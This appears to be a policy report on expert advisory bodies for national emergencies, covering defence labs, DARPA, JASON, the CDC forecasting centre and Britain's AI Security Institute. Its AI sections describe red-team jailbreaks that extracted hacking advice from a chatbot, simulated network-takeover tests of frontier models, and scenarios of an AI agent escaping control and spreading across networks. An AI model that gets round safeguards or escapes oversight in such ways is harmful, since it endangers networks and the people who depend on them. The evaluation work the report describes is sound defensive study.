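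During the Covid-19 pandemic, Dstl set up a testing laboratory at Porton Down in three weeks, using staff and buildings it already had (Civil Service blog, 2021). Some of the scientists had worked on the Salisbury attack. In its annual report, Dstl (2021) counted nearly 800 requests for help with the pandemic and more than 300 staff working on it at the peak. But the new laboratory helped the civilian system only indirectly, because its purpose was to give the defence ministry its own tests so that the ministry would not use up the national supply.

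### Who pays for Dstl?

In 2024/25 Dstl had the equivalent of 4,874 full-time staff and an income of £971 million, of which 93% came from the defence ministry and £56 million from other government departments (Dstl, 2025). The defence ministry pays only Dstl's running costs, while other departments pay the full cost, including a contribution to buildings and equipment (Dstl, 2025). This is reasonable, because the defence ministry funds the buildings separately, but it makes Dstl look expensive to a civilian department worried about something that may never happen.

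Defence priorities also influence which work Dstl accepts. All requests now go through a "single front door", where staff decide which are most important. Dstl's chairman reported that this had saved money by identifying requests that did not wholly fit defence priorities. In April 2025 the government moved Dstl into a group responsible mainly for buying and maintaining military equipment, which may lead it to focus more on the armed forces' needs.

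A civilian department can get reliable help from a defence research agency if it funds that help continuously. The Home Office funds Dstl's Forensic Explosives Laboratory, whose scientists reached the Manchester Arena within hours of the 2017 bombing and identified the explosives in less than 36 hours. In 2018 the Home Office also transferred its science and technology centre to Dstl.

Permanent laboratories can still lose funding. Dstl's income fell by £131 million in 2024/25, largely because the defence ministry was short of money. Dstl cut its spending on outside suppliers by £146 million, more than the fall in income. This protected its own staff and equipment but left less money for the universities and companies that bring in new ideas. If Cohen and Levinthal are right about inward-looking teams, Dstl could not safely do this for long.

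### The American nuclear laboratories

The three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are much larger, employing roughly 40,000 people in total. Contractors run them for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy.

Their scientists also staff the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which was set up in the mid-1970s after an extortionist claimed to have a nuclear bomb in Boston. Its members search for radioactive material, examine suspected devices and advise on how to make them safe. Most have ordinary jobs at the laboratories and also train for emergencies. The team resembles a reserve, but its members already have clearances and use many of the same skills every day.

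The same instruments can measure the effects of an accident. In March 2011 NNSA sent specialists to Japan to map Fukushima's fallout from the air. The Deepwater Horizon spill was a less familiar problem for the laboratories.

### DARPA and the RNA vaccines

The American government created the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Its mission is to create and prevent "technological surprise", and it has no laboratories of its own. According to DARPA, its budget was $4.322 billion for 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

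DARPA's programme managers have unusual freedom. Each one chooses a problem, plans a programme, sets milestones and oversees the researchers. They come from universities, companies, the armed forces or elsewhere in government. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, they typically serve less than five years. A manager who wants to test a doubtful idea can start with a small grant, which DARPA calls a "seedling". If a project misses its milestones, DARPA can stop funding it without closing a laboratory or dismissing permanent staff.

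Short postings weakened Japan's nuclear regulator, but DARPA hires people who already know their field.

DARPA lists early investment in RNA vaccines among its achievements. An RNA vaccine carries instructions for making part of a virus, usually a single protein. The body makes the protein and learns to recognise it. To target another virus, a manufacturer can change the instructions and keep most of the production process, which is a great advantage against a new disease. In 2013 DARPA awarded up to $25 million to Moderna, then a young company, and seven years later Moderna produced one of the first Covid-19 vaccines.

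DARPA does not deserve most of the credit. University scientists had already made the crucial discoveries about RNA, and private investors and civilian agencies paid for much of the later work. DARPA also advertises its successes more than its failures, and an agency like this should have many failures. If 20 programmes each have a 1 in 10 chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed, but on average 18 will fail.

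DARPA therefore helps a government prepare for future emergencies but is poorly suited to responding to a current one. It funds research until somebody has shown that an idea can work, then relies on other organisations to develop and use it. A government with only DARPA would have promising vaccine technology but nobody to test or distribute the vaccine.

### Contracted institutes

An American agency usually gives an FFRDC a renewable contract of up to five years. The agency lets the centre see sensitive information that ordinary contractors cannot, and in return the centre must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with companies for ordinary work. The two normally agree on a research programme, and the centre delivers its results as reports, briefings or engineering advice.

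RAND, which began as an air force project in 1946, runs federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) that study defence and security policy. MITRE runs FFRDCs that do more engineering, including work on air traffic control and computer security. The category is broad and legally includes the nuclear weapons laboratories.

The long contracts let staff build knowledge of an agency's problems, and the institutes can pay more than the civil service. But the sponsor chooses most of the questions and decides whether to renew the contract. In April 2025 the government extended MITRE's contract to run a public catalogue of software flaws, which security teams around the world rely on, within a day of its expiry.

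### The attempt to end JASON

JASON is a group of about 70 scientists, most of them university professors, who study technical problems for the American government in their spare time. Many have high-level security clearances. Government agencies propose and pay for the studies, and members do much of the work together over several weeks each summer, mostly in the San Diego area. They then brief the agency and give it a report, which it may keep secret.

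JASON chooses its own members, so officials cannot fill it with people who agree with them. DARPA stopped sponsoring the group in 2002 after JASON refused to admit members DARPA had picked, and another part of the Pentagon took over. JASON's advice could also be unwelcome. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reports that the group had pressed the government to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests.

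By 2019 MITRE was managing JASON under a contract with the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The office had invited bids for a new contract and planned to announce the winner in mid-March. On 28 March, two days before the old contract expired, the office cancelled the competition, according to an official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. It offered instead to pay for a single study, without the arrangement that let other agencies order studies of their own.

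The office would not discuss its reasons, so it is hard to say whether it disliked JASON's advice or wanted less of it. Cost is an unconvincing explanation, because JASON's next contract was worth about $9 million a year, or about 0.2% of DARPA's current budget.

The Pentagon's decision to drop JASON also affected agencies that still wanted the group's help. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA* reported that NNSA was planning studies on the cyber security of operating equipment, the detection of nuclear explosions and the ageing of plutonium. NNSA kept the group going for a year. On 3 May members of Congress from both parties protested to the Pentagon in a letter, which the Federation of American Scientists published.

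In December Congress told the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON. Congress expected the acquisition office to manage the contract instead of the office that had cancelled it (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). The law called for continuing advice on matters including "existential and technologically-amplified threats". The Pentagon requested no money for JASON in its next budget, so the House of Representatives added $3 million, according to a later Federation of American Scientists account.

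According to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, the Pentagon gave MITRE a new contract worth up to $47.0 million in March 2021 and had committed $46.0 million of it by March 2026. That month the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had tried to end the arrangement seven years earlier, ordered another year of management support. The order is worth up to $7.0 million and ends in February 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026).

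JASON was still working in 2026, but its main contract was due to expire on 27 August and its future again depended on a new one. In May the Pentagon asked which federally funded research and development centres and university research centres might want to manage JASON next, in a notice recorded in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. It limited the choice to these centres because the research had to be unbiased, and it called for at least four meetings a year.

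JASON survived in 2019 largely because it had more than one customer. NNSA could pay for it when the Pentagon would not, and Congress knew its work well enough to object. Dstl gets almost all its money from one ministry, so it would have no comparable backer if that ministry withdrew its funding.

### The Pentagon's boards

The Defense Science Board, founded in 1956, was a standing committee of outside experts that advised the Pentagon's leaders, usually through temporary task forces. The newer Defense Innovation Board, founded in 2016, had closer ties to technology companies. In April 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory committees. On 29 January 2026 he ordered the merger of the two boards, as announced in the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). (The Trump administration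 calls the defence department the Department of War.)

The new board had 33 members after a second round of appointments, according to the Department of War. They include two former directors of DARPA, a former director of both Los Alamos and Livermore, and eight retired military officers. Congress set the board's first tasks, on a missile test range in the Pacific and the Pentagon's methods of delivering software. Neither has much to do with extreme risks, though judging a new board by its first assignments would be unfair.

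The Pentagon says the merger will create "one voice for innovation" and replace "competing recommendations". Roger Koppl would presumably say that it has given up a safeguard by ending that competition. We don't know how much the old boards competed, since they specialised in different things. Officials will find a single board easier to use, but they will be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

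The merger also came as the government was cutting support for the research such boards draw on. According to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026), the latest version of the year's defence bill would cut Pentagon support for basic research at American universities by nearly 5%.

| Body | Size and money | Who sets the questions | How results reach decisions |
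|---|---|---|---|
| Dstl | 4,874 staff; income of £971 million in 2024/25 | Mainly the defence ministry and armed forces | Advice to ministers, officials, commanders and emergency services |
| US nuclear weapons laboratories | Roughly 40,000 staff; billions of dollars a year each | Mainly NNSA | Regular reports on the weapons; direct advice in an emergency |
| DARPA | $4.3 billion in 2026 | Programme managers, with their directors' approval | Armed forces, agencies or companies adopt the technology |
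| RAND and MITRE | RAND has roughly 2,000 staff; MITRE has several times as many and receives over $2 billion a year | Sponsoring agencies, in discussion with the institute | Reports, briefings and engineering advice |
| JASON | About 70 part-time members; about $9 million a year | Agencies that pay for studies | Reports and briefings to those agencies |
| Science, Technology and Innovation Board | 33 part-time members | Pentagon leaders and Congress | Recommendations to Pentagon leaders |

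### When the sponsor dislikes the answer

Dstl also had an argument with its sponsor after the Salisbury poisoning. On 3 April 2018 its chief executive, Gary Aitkenhead, told Sky News that his scientists had identified a military-grade Novichok but had not verified its precise source. He added that finding out where it was made was not their job, and that the government had used other sources to reach its conclusions (KCUR, 2018).

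The foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, had already said in an interview that Porton Down's people were "absolutely categorical" about the poison's source. Channel 4 News' *Did Boris Johnson lie about Porton Down's evidence against Russia?* noted that the two accounts did not seem to match. The government replied, in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2018), that the laboratory's identification was only part of the evidence. According to Casalicchio's *Senior minister 'says security lab intervention unhelpful' in ex-spy poison case*, a senior minister reportedly complained about Aitkenhead's remarks, which Vladimir Putin had seized on.

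Aitkenhead was right to comment only on the chemistry. Hughes later identified three Russian suspects from evidence a chemistry laboratory could not have produced, including security camera footage, telephone records and false visa documents. If Aitkenhead had supported Johnson's stronger claim, the government would have had better press coverage that week, but people would have had less reason to trust the laboratory the next time.

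This disagreement became public because a television reporter asked the question. Much defence advice is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a minister has exaggerated it or the scientists made a mistake. Secrecy is sometimes unavoidable, since nobody should publish instructions for making a nerve agent, but it prevents the kind of outside checking that showed estimates of the Deepwater Horizon leak were too low.

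### Enemies and accidents

Defence agencies exist to deal with enemies, and their budgets suggest that they pay less attention to accidents and natural hazards. This matters less for hazards that require the same tools as an attack. A laboratory that can identify an anthrax attack can also identify a natural outbreak, and instruments that detect a hidden bomb can measure fallout from a damaged reactor. RNA vaccines work equally well whether a virus emerged naturally or came from a weapons programme.

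The overlap is much smaller for volcanoes or the economic effects of a lockdown. Even in a pandemic, a defence laboratory meets only some of a country's needs. Porton Down could process tests, but it could not run a national contact-tracing system or tell ministers what would happen to schools. Civilian departments need their own staff for that work.

### What do defence agencies do about AI?

Defence agencies are especially well placed to judge whether an AI model could help somebody build a weapon, because testers have to know which technical details are dangerous and many of those details are secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024. In 2025 the agency and the company announced that they had developed a filter to recognise dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Independent academics could not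 easily have done this work, because they lack lawful access to the information needed to assess the model's answers.

Much of the other work concerns computer security. DARPA ran a two-year competition, ending in August 2025, to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws. MITRE maintains a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Dstl is a partner in Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024. AISI has its own links with the intelligence agencies.

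RAND has also studied whether AI could help terrorists. It asked teams to plan an imaginary biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. In 2024 RAND reported no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. Models have improved so much since then that the result is now mainly useful as an example of how to run such a test.

JASON's advice on AI is also out of date. In 2017 it told the Pentagon that most computer scientists thought warnings of an existential threat from AI were uninformed at best. That may have been a fair account of opinion at the time, but a government that relied on it for long would have missed a large change in the technology and in experts' views. AI changes so fast that a panel that writes a report and then turns to another subject is a poor substitute for people who keep testing new models.

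The permanent agencies have few AI experts. The Institute for Law & AI, in a report on how to bring in outside experts during an AI crisis, described the teams at DARPA and the national laboratories as small, overextended and without the range of disciplines that a major crisis might require. It found most of the relevant expertise in companies, universities and non-profit bodies, including RAND and MITRE. Its scenarios include attacks by hostile states and accidents, such as an AI agent that escapes its controls and spreads across computer networks. Defence agencies have more experience with hostile states than with accidents of this kind.

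Good advice on AI can also lose its influence when leadership changes. The Defense Innovation Board proposed ethical principles for military AI, and the Pentagon adopted them in 2020. According to Washington Technology, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does not mention them and directs the department to use standard wording that permits "any lawful use".

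## What do civilian agencies and national academies contribute?

Civilian departments are responsible for many of the hazards that could become national emergencies. In 2021 Britain's environment department led on nine of the risks in the national assessment, including floods and damage to the water supply. It also led recovery from 13 others, particularly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. Few people who run such departments are scientists, so they need someone to turn research into advice they can use.

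### What can a chief scientific adviser do?

A chief scientific adviser can see much of a department's work. Gideon Henderson, then the environment department's adviser, told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that the department's specialist teams reported to him and that he could challenge them. Exercises helped him decide what to challenge. Shortly before Covid-19, his department took part in one about a national blackout. One of the big questions was how people would get water, since gravity delivers some of Britain's supply but the rest needs electric pumps.

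Advisers also share information between departments. If wheat rust, a crop disease, is spreading abroad, the foreign ministry's adviser can tell Henderson's team what scientists in the affected countries have learned about stopping it.

Advisers can commission small pieces of work. During the pandemic Henderson brought academics together to examine whether people could catch Covid-19 from drinking water or swimming, and a standing sub-committee looked at ferrets, rodents and pets. The Government Office for Science had an outside academic study the methods of the National Security Risk Assessment in 2018. The office also writes papers on emerging technologies. Sir Patrick Vallance told the committee that these focused largely on opportunities, though they also covered threats. With that focus, the office could easily miss a danger.

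Advisers can block very little. Another team of officials was responsible for the risk assessment, and Vallance said his role was to "comment on, help and probe methodology". He and his colleagues worried that officials would set budgets by the colour of a risk's box on the chart. Vallance did not think this had happened, but the advisers could only make clear that it would be a misuse of the chart. Their objections could also take years to have any effect. In 2019 they raised concerns about the method and suggested that the Royal Academy of Engineering review it. The next assessment, in 2022, extended the outlook for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five.

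A veto would make scientists responsible for choices that involve values as well as facts, which is a good reason to withhold it. But an adviser without a veto depends on personal standing, which a House of Lords inquiry found to be uneven across departments, according to Doubleday and Wilsdon. The Lords wanted eminent outsiders in these posts and criticised the appointment of civil servants. Several contributors to Doubleday and Wilsdon's collection cared more about whether an adviser could find the right experts and work with politicians. Sir John Beddington, who left the top post in 2013, regretted that the network had no senior champion for social science.

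### From volunteer modellers to a forecasting centre

For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, relied heavily on universities to produce the forecasts that advisers might ask for. Since 2013 it has invited outside teams to forecast each flu season. In April 2020 researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up a similar effort for Covid-19, a hub that collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them into a single "ensemble".

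The hub came to use the median (middle) forecast, so that one extreme estimate would have little effect. If five teams predict 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 5,000 deaths, the median is 1,000 but the average is 1,760. This combined forecast, called an ensemble, was more reliable than almost any single team's, although accuracy fell quickly for predictions more than a few weeks ahead.

Many of the modellers were volunteers or had put aside other research. Universities reward original papers more than a dependable weekly service, and few academics had time to answer a particular state's questions about its hospitals. In 2020 the epidemiologists Caitlin Rivers and Dylan George called for a permanent forecasting centre modelled on the National Weather Service, whose forecasters have their own observations and computers and learn from their mistakes every day.

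CDC created the Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics in 2021, with an initial $200 million from a pandemic relief law. In its *Justification of Estimates for Appropriation Committees*, CDC argues that the country has too little capacity to model outbreaks and that no market yet exists for the service. That is plausible, because a good public forecast helps people whether or not they paid for it.

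Forecasting an epidemic differs from forecasting the weather because a frightening forecast may persuade people to stay at home and so slow the epidemic, whereas a storm's course doesn't depend on how people react. A new disease also has no past seasons to learn from. Still, flu gives the centre practice every winter, which is more than most bodies that prepare for pandemics get.

### What has the centre produced?

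CDC says the centre has supported 19 outbreak responses and developed 40 tools, with 11 more on the way. These numbers don't show whether anyone made a better decision. One tool, a measles simulator, lets a local official switch isolation, quarantine and vaccination on or off and compare the results. This is more useful than a single forecast to an official who has to choose between those measures.

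The centre also estimates *Rt*, the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. An epidemic grows when *Rt* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. If each round of infection takes three days, three weeks contain seven rounds. Over that time, an *Rt* of 1.2 would multiply new infections by 1.2⁷, or about 3.6, while an *Rt* of 0.9 would cut them by about half. New infections peak as *Rt* drops below 1, so a good estimate can reveal the peak before hospital admissions start to fall.

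CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024) gives estimates of epidemic trends for Covid-19, flu and RSV, another respiratory virus. The estimates cover the country, each state and smaller areas based on where people go to hospital. In October 2026 CDC launched a forecasting website that also uses trend estimates. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), the agency says it can identify state peaks two to three weeks earlier than older methods could, and local peaks up to a week and a half earlier. This means recognising a peak sooner, not predicting it three weeks ahead. The site has not yet been through a full winter.

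Events in 2024 provide a better argument for permanent staff. The requirement for American hospitals to report admissions lapsed for several months, and the centre rebuilt its models to use emergency department data as well. Volunteers might have done the same, but none of them would have been responsible for it.

CDC still uses outside forecasters. Last winter it asked academic, industry and government teams for weekly forecasts (CDC, *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation*, 2026). CDC's forecasting centre also supports Insight Net, a network of outside experts. In November 2026 CDC gave an award to a new flu forecasting centre at the University of Texas (Yarbrough, *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC*, 2026). So CDC has brought only part of the work in-house. Its own modellers can compare the outside forecasts and explain them to health departments, much as an intelligent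 customer would.

### The centre's money and staff

The centre shares a budget line with a data platform for emergencies. CDC's *FY 2026 Operating Plan* shows that line falling by 45%, from $55 million in the 2025 budget year to $30 million in 2026. The plan does not divide the money between the two, so the centre's own share could have fallen by more or less than 45%.

It has also lost staff or come close to losing them. In February 2025 CDC dismissed about 750 employees, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that some of them modelled outbreaks. On 10 October the government sent layoff notices to more than 1,300 CDC employees. Newsday reported that about 20 of them worked at the forecasting centre. The government withdrew around 700 of the notices the next day, and a judge halted the rest the following week, WYSU (2025) reported. The judge's order left those employees on paid leave.

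Congress responded with some protection in its 2026 budget law. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) explains that the law makes CDC's programme amounts binding for the first time and requires the health department to support enough staff to carry out its legal duties.

The administration's budget request for 2027 could weaken this protection for the centre by moving it into a $280 million line for modernising health data. The line would receive $65 million more than its parts did in 2026, but CDC could spend less on forecasting because only the total would be fixed. Public health groups have asked Congress for $100 million for the centre alone, in a letter on the website of NEHA, an association of environmental health professionals.

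### Why measurement needs permanent staff

Forecasters need data they can compare. If one laboratory's instrument reads 10% too high and another's reads 10% too low, the first will report a figure 22% higher for identical samples. Officials may then think that an outbreak or a leak is getting worse when nothing has changed. Laboratories avoid this by checking their instruments against a reference sample whose contents are known.

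In the United States, many of these samples come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. In 2020, NIST made harmless fragments of the coronavirus's genetic material so that laboratories could check their tests.

A temporary committee could choose a standard but not maintain it, because samples decay or run out and somebody has to make a new batch and prove that it matches the old one. NIST also has no product to sell, which makes it easier for competing companies to accept its tests. But it cannot force most of them to accept, and winning agreement is slow. For example, in 2016 it began looking for encryption that future quantum computers could not break, and invited cryptographers around the world to attack the candidates. It published the first three standards in 2024.

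Eight years is far too long for AI. NIST houses the government's AI testing centre, CAISSI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until 2026. *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026) describes how the centre asked the public for information on securing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Testers also face a problem similar to that of ageing samples. Once the best models can pass a test easily, testers need a harder one and a way to compare new results with old.

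### The National Academies

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are private non-profits that work under a charter Congress granted in 1863. Government agencies pay them to answer questions through "consensus studies". The sponsor and the Academies' staff first agree on a written task, a timetable and a price, which a governing committee must approve. The Academies then choose a committee of experts, which gathers evidence and tries to agree on findings and recommendations.

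Independent reviewers check the draft. According to the National Academies, reviewers should judge whether the evidence supports the report, not whether they agree with it. The Academies publish the reviewers' names but keep their comments confidential.

A typical study takes 18 to 24 months, according to PolicyRisk, a website about public policy. The sponsor helps to set the question but cannot control the study's conclusions or delay its publication. CDC's 2026 budget includes $1 million for one such study, which is good value for a question that will still matter in two years. But a study that starts after an outbreak begins will probably finish too late to help with it.

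The Academies therefore also produce "rapid expert consultations", which they used early in the Covid-19 pandemic. On 1 April 2020 one of their standing committees told the White House that the limited research so far was consistent with people spreading the virus simply by breathing. The CDC recommended cloth face coverings two days later, although it was already considering the change.

In June 2026 the Academies published the consultation *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026). Only three people wrote it, two university researchers and a former Microsoft engineer, and they take responsibility for its content themselves. A family fund that supports rapid work in general paid for it, so the Academies did not have to wait for a government contract, but no department had committed to using the findings.

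The consultation concludes that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the near term. An attacker can use AI to find a flaw, write code to exploit it and deceive an employee, all faster and with less skill than before. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and repair systems that people are still using, which is harder to speed up. In the longer run, the consultation predicts that AI will help defenders continuously search their own systems, which they can see more fully than an attacker can. In its assessment, restricting access to the best models would help only for a limited time. It also warns that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend computers, and developing such methods is the kind of work a measurement agency exists to do.

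The consultation's terms ruled out formal findings, recommendations or policy advice. A formal recommendation asks a specific body to take a specific action, so others can check later whether it did. The consultation informed ministers about the problem but left them free to do nothing, even though the press release, Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), said that security across society "must rise".

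### Europe's shared research service

The Joint Research Centre employs many of the European Commission's own scientists. It began in the late 1950s as a nuclear research body and now has nearly 3,000 staff at sites in five countries. It works for departments across the Commission, runs systems that forecast floods and forest fires, and still studies nuclear safety. Small departments can use laboratories that none of them could justify alone, but they have to compete for the centre's time. Because the centre's scientists work for the institution whose policies they help to assess, the Commission still needs outside reviewers.

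### How do civilian and defence bodies compare?

The differences between civilian and defence bodies are tendencies, and most have exceptions.

| | Civilian bodies | Defence bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Usually publish their data and methods | Keep much of their work secret |
| Speed | Fast where data already arrive daily; slow for academy studies | Fast where laboratories and cleared staff are ready |
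| Funding | Often depends on yearly budgets or single contracts | Usually larger, but sponsors can still cut it |
| Secret information | Few staff have clearance | Routine access |
| Commercial information | Regulators can demand it; other bodies rely on agreements | Mostly from companies that work for the armed forces |

Openness is probably the greatest civilian advantage because outsiders can find mistakes, but civilian agencies can lose it if they stop publishing the data that outside modellers need to check forecasts. Wen's column *The CDC is in chaos. But here's where it's devastating* cites a study that found CDC had paused nearly half of its regularly updated databases without explanation between May and October 2025. Most of the paused databases covered vaccinations or the spread of infectious diseases.

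Civilian agencies can be very fast when information reaches them automatically. About 7,200 American healthcare facilities send CDC data on patients' symptoms and diagnoses in nearly real time. Defence laboratories probably don't have as wide a view of ordinary illness. But when Congress fails to pass a budget, the health department (HHS) plans for only about 36% of CDC's staff to keep working and for CDC to stop analysing disease surveillance data.

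Relying on universities would not solve the funding problem. The Congressional Research Service counted 444 CDC grants that the government had terminated by May 2026, with $5.78 billion unspent.

### Do civilian agencies suit accidents better?

One argument for leaving attacks to defence agencies and accidents to civilian ones is that preventing accidents depends on people admitting mistakes, which they may be reluctant to do to an agency that looks for enemies. American pilots have been able to report their own errors in confidence since 1976 through a system run by NASA, the civilian space agency, but they trust it largely because NASA does not regulate or punish them. A civilian regulator with the power to fine them might receive far fewer reports.

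In practice, the work of civilian and defence agencies already overlaps. CDC's Biothreat Radar programme looks for dangerous germs whether they are natural, accidental or deliberate. Powers Health's *700 CDC layoffs reversed amid backlash over cuts to disease response teams* (2025) reports that some civilian health officials who received layoff notices had top-secret clearance and worked with intelligence agencies on weaponised pathogens. In Britain, Henderson's civilian department had to plan for attacks on the water supply. Defence agencies also deal with accidents, as American nuclear specialists did when they mapped the fallout from Fukushima.

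Civilian agencies have an advantage with natural outbreaks and everyday accidents because they routinely monitor hospitals, farms and factories. Vallance told the Lords committee that infections passing from animals to people were still by far the biggest biological risk, ahead of laboratory accidents or attacks. A government that left biological risks mainly to its defence agencies would pay most attention to the less likely causes.

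The cause of an emergency is also often unknown at first, as it was in Salisbury. If the nerve agent there had leaked from a laboratory by accident, the same paramedics and doctors would have treated the victims and needed the same help from Porton Down.

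## How did Britain build an AI testing institute inside government?

Britain put its main AI testing unit, the AI Security Institute (AISI), in a civilian department but staffed it partly from the intelligence agencies. AISI studies both accidents and attacks, including AI systems that evade human control and criminals who use a chatbot to plan a cyber attack. It can't make companies cooperate, so its record is also evidence of how far in-house expertise can go without legal authority.

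### From taskforce to institute

Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister in 2023, traces AISI to a meeting in Downing Street that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI companies. He recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of AI development was "surprising even to them".

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, named for large, general-purpose AI models. The taskforce began in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). In its first 11 weeks of work it recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, according to the institute's timeline. Sunak announced the permanent institute in November at an international summit at Bletchley Park. By February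 2024 the institute had begun testing models before their release, and by May it had more than 30 technical staff. Ten months from taskforce to first tests is quick for a new government body but would be far too slow in an emergency.

The Labour government that took office in 2024 renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, though the OECD dates the change to January. The name reflected a broader interest in cyber attacks and other hostile uses of AI. AISI had already tested models for cyber, chemical and biological risks in spring 2024, so the new name probably affected its public emphasis more than its daily work.

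The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no separate legal existence. It describes itself as a directorate, an ordinary division of a government department. Ministers can therefore move, rename or close it without a new law, and they moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. This status has done it little harm so far, since three prime ministers from two parties have kept it.

Its leaders have changed more often. The first director was Ollie Ilott. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025. A year later the director was Henry de Zoete, who now shares the job with Nate Burnikell. Ilott was chosen in August 2026 to run a new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, was AISI's chief technology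 officer and the prime minister's AI adviser until the end of September 2026. She then became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

### How large is it?

Published figures for the size of the AI Security Institute (AISI) seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. The Star's figure of "roughly 100 employees" probably leaves out most of those teams.

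| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| More than 30 staff (May 2024) | Technical staff only |
| More than 100 staff (mid-2026) | Technical staff only |
| £66 million | Funding for one financial year |
| £360 million | Total government backing, over an unstated period |
| More than £15 million | Grants for research, much of it outside AISI |
| More than £1.5 billion | National computing programmes that AISI shares with other users |

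At £66 million a year, £360 million would last about five and a half years. The Star compares that total with the roughly $10 million that AISI's American counterpart, then called CAISI, would receive in 2026 alone, which makes the gap look nearly fifty-fold. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* makes the fairer comparison, between annual budgets, and finds that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

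### What happens to a new model

The work starts when a company agrees to let AISI's staff use a model, often before its release. Some companies have standing arrangements with AISI. Google DeepMind, for example, signed a new research agreement in December 2025. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release.

AISI's teams then run two main kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, and safeguard tests measure how well the company's protections stop people from using that ability. In safeguard tests, AISI's "red team" acts as attackers and tries to get dangerous help that the model should refuse to give. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. The red team recently took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

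AISI reports such flaws to the company, which tries to fix them and tells AISI what it has done. AISI also briefs ministers and works with the security agencies, especially the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. It publishes some of its results and has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement.

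The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two sets of tests. One set uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each of these exercises tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in the right order. AISI had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI limited how much text each model could process in a run, and Mythos Preview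 was still improving at the limit, so an attacker who could pay for more processing might have got further.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six could easily be luck, but the newer version was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

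AISI concluded from the April test that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say how the model would do against strong defences. Nobody was defending the test network, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the test assumed that the attacker had already got inside.

AISI may have worked on the tests for more than six days, since it often receives models before they are announced. But it could publish so soon only because it had been testing AI models' hacking abilities since 2023 and already had the simulated network and other models' scores. A panel of equally good experts formed on 7 April would have had nothing to compare the results with.

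### Zero Energy

AISI then built harder networks in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had beaten it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

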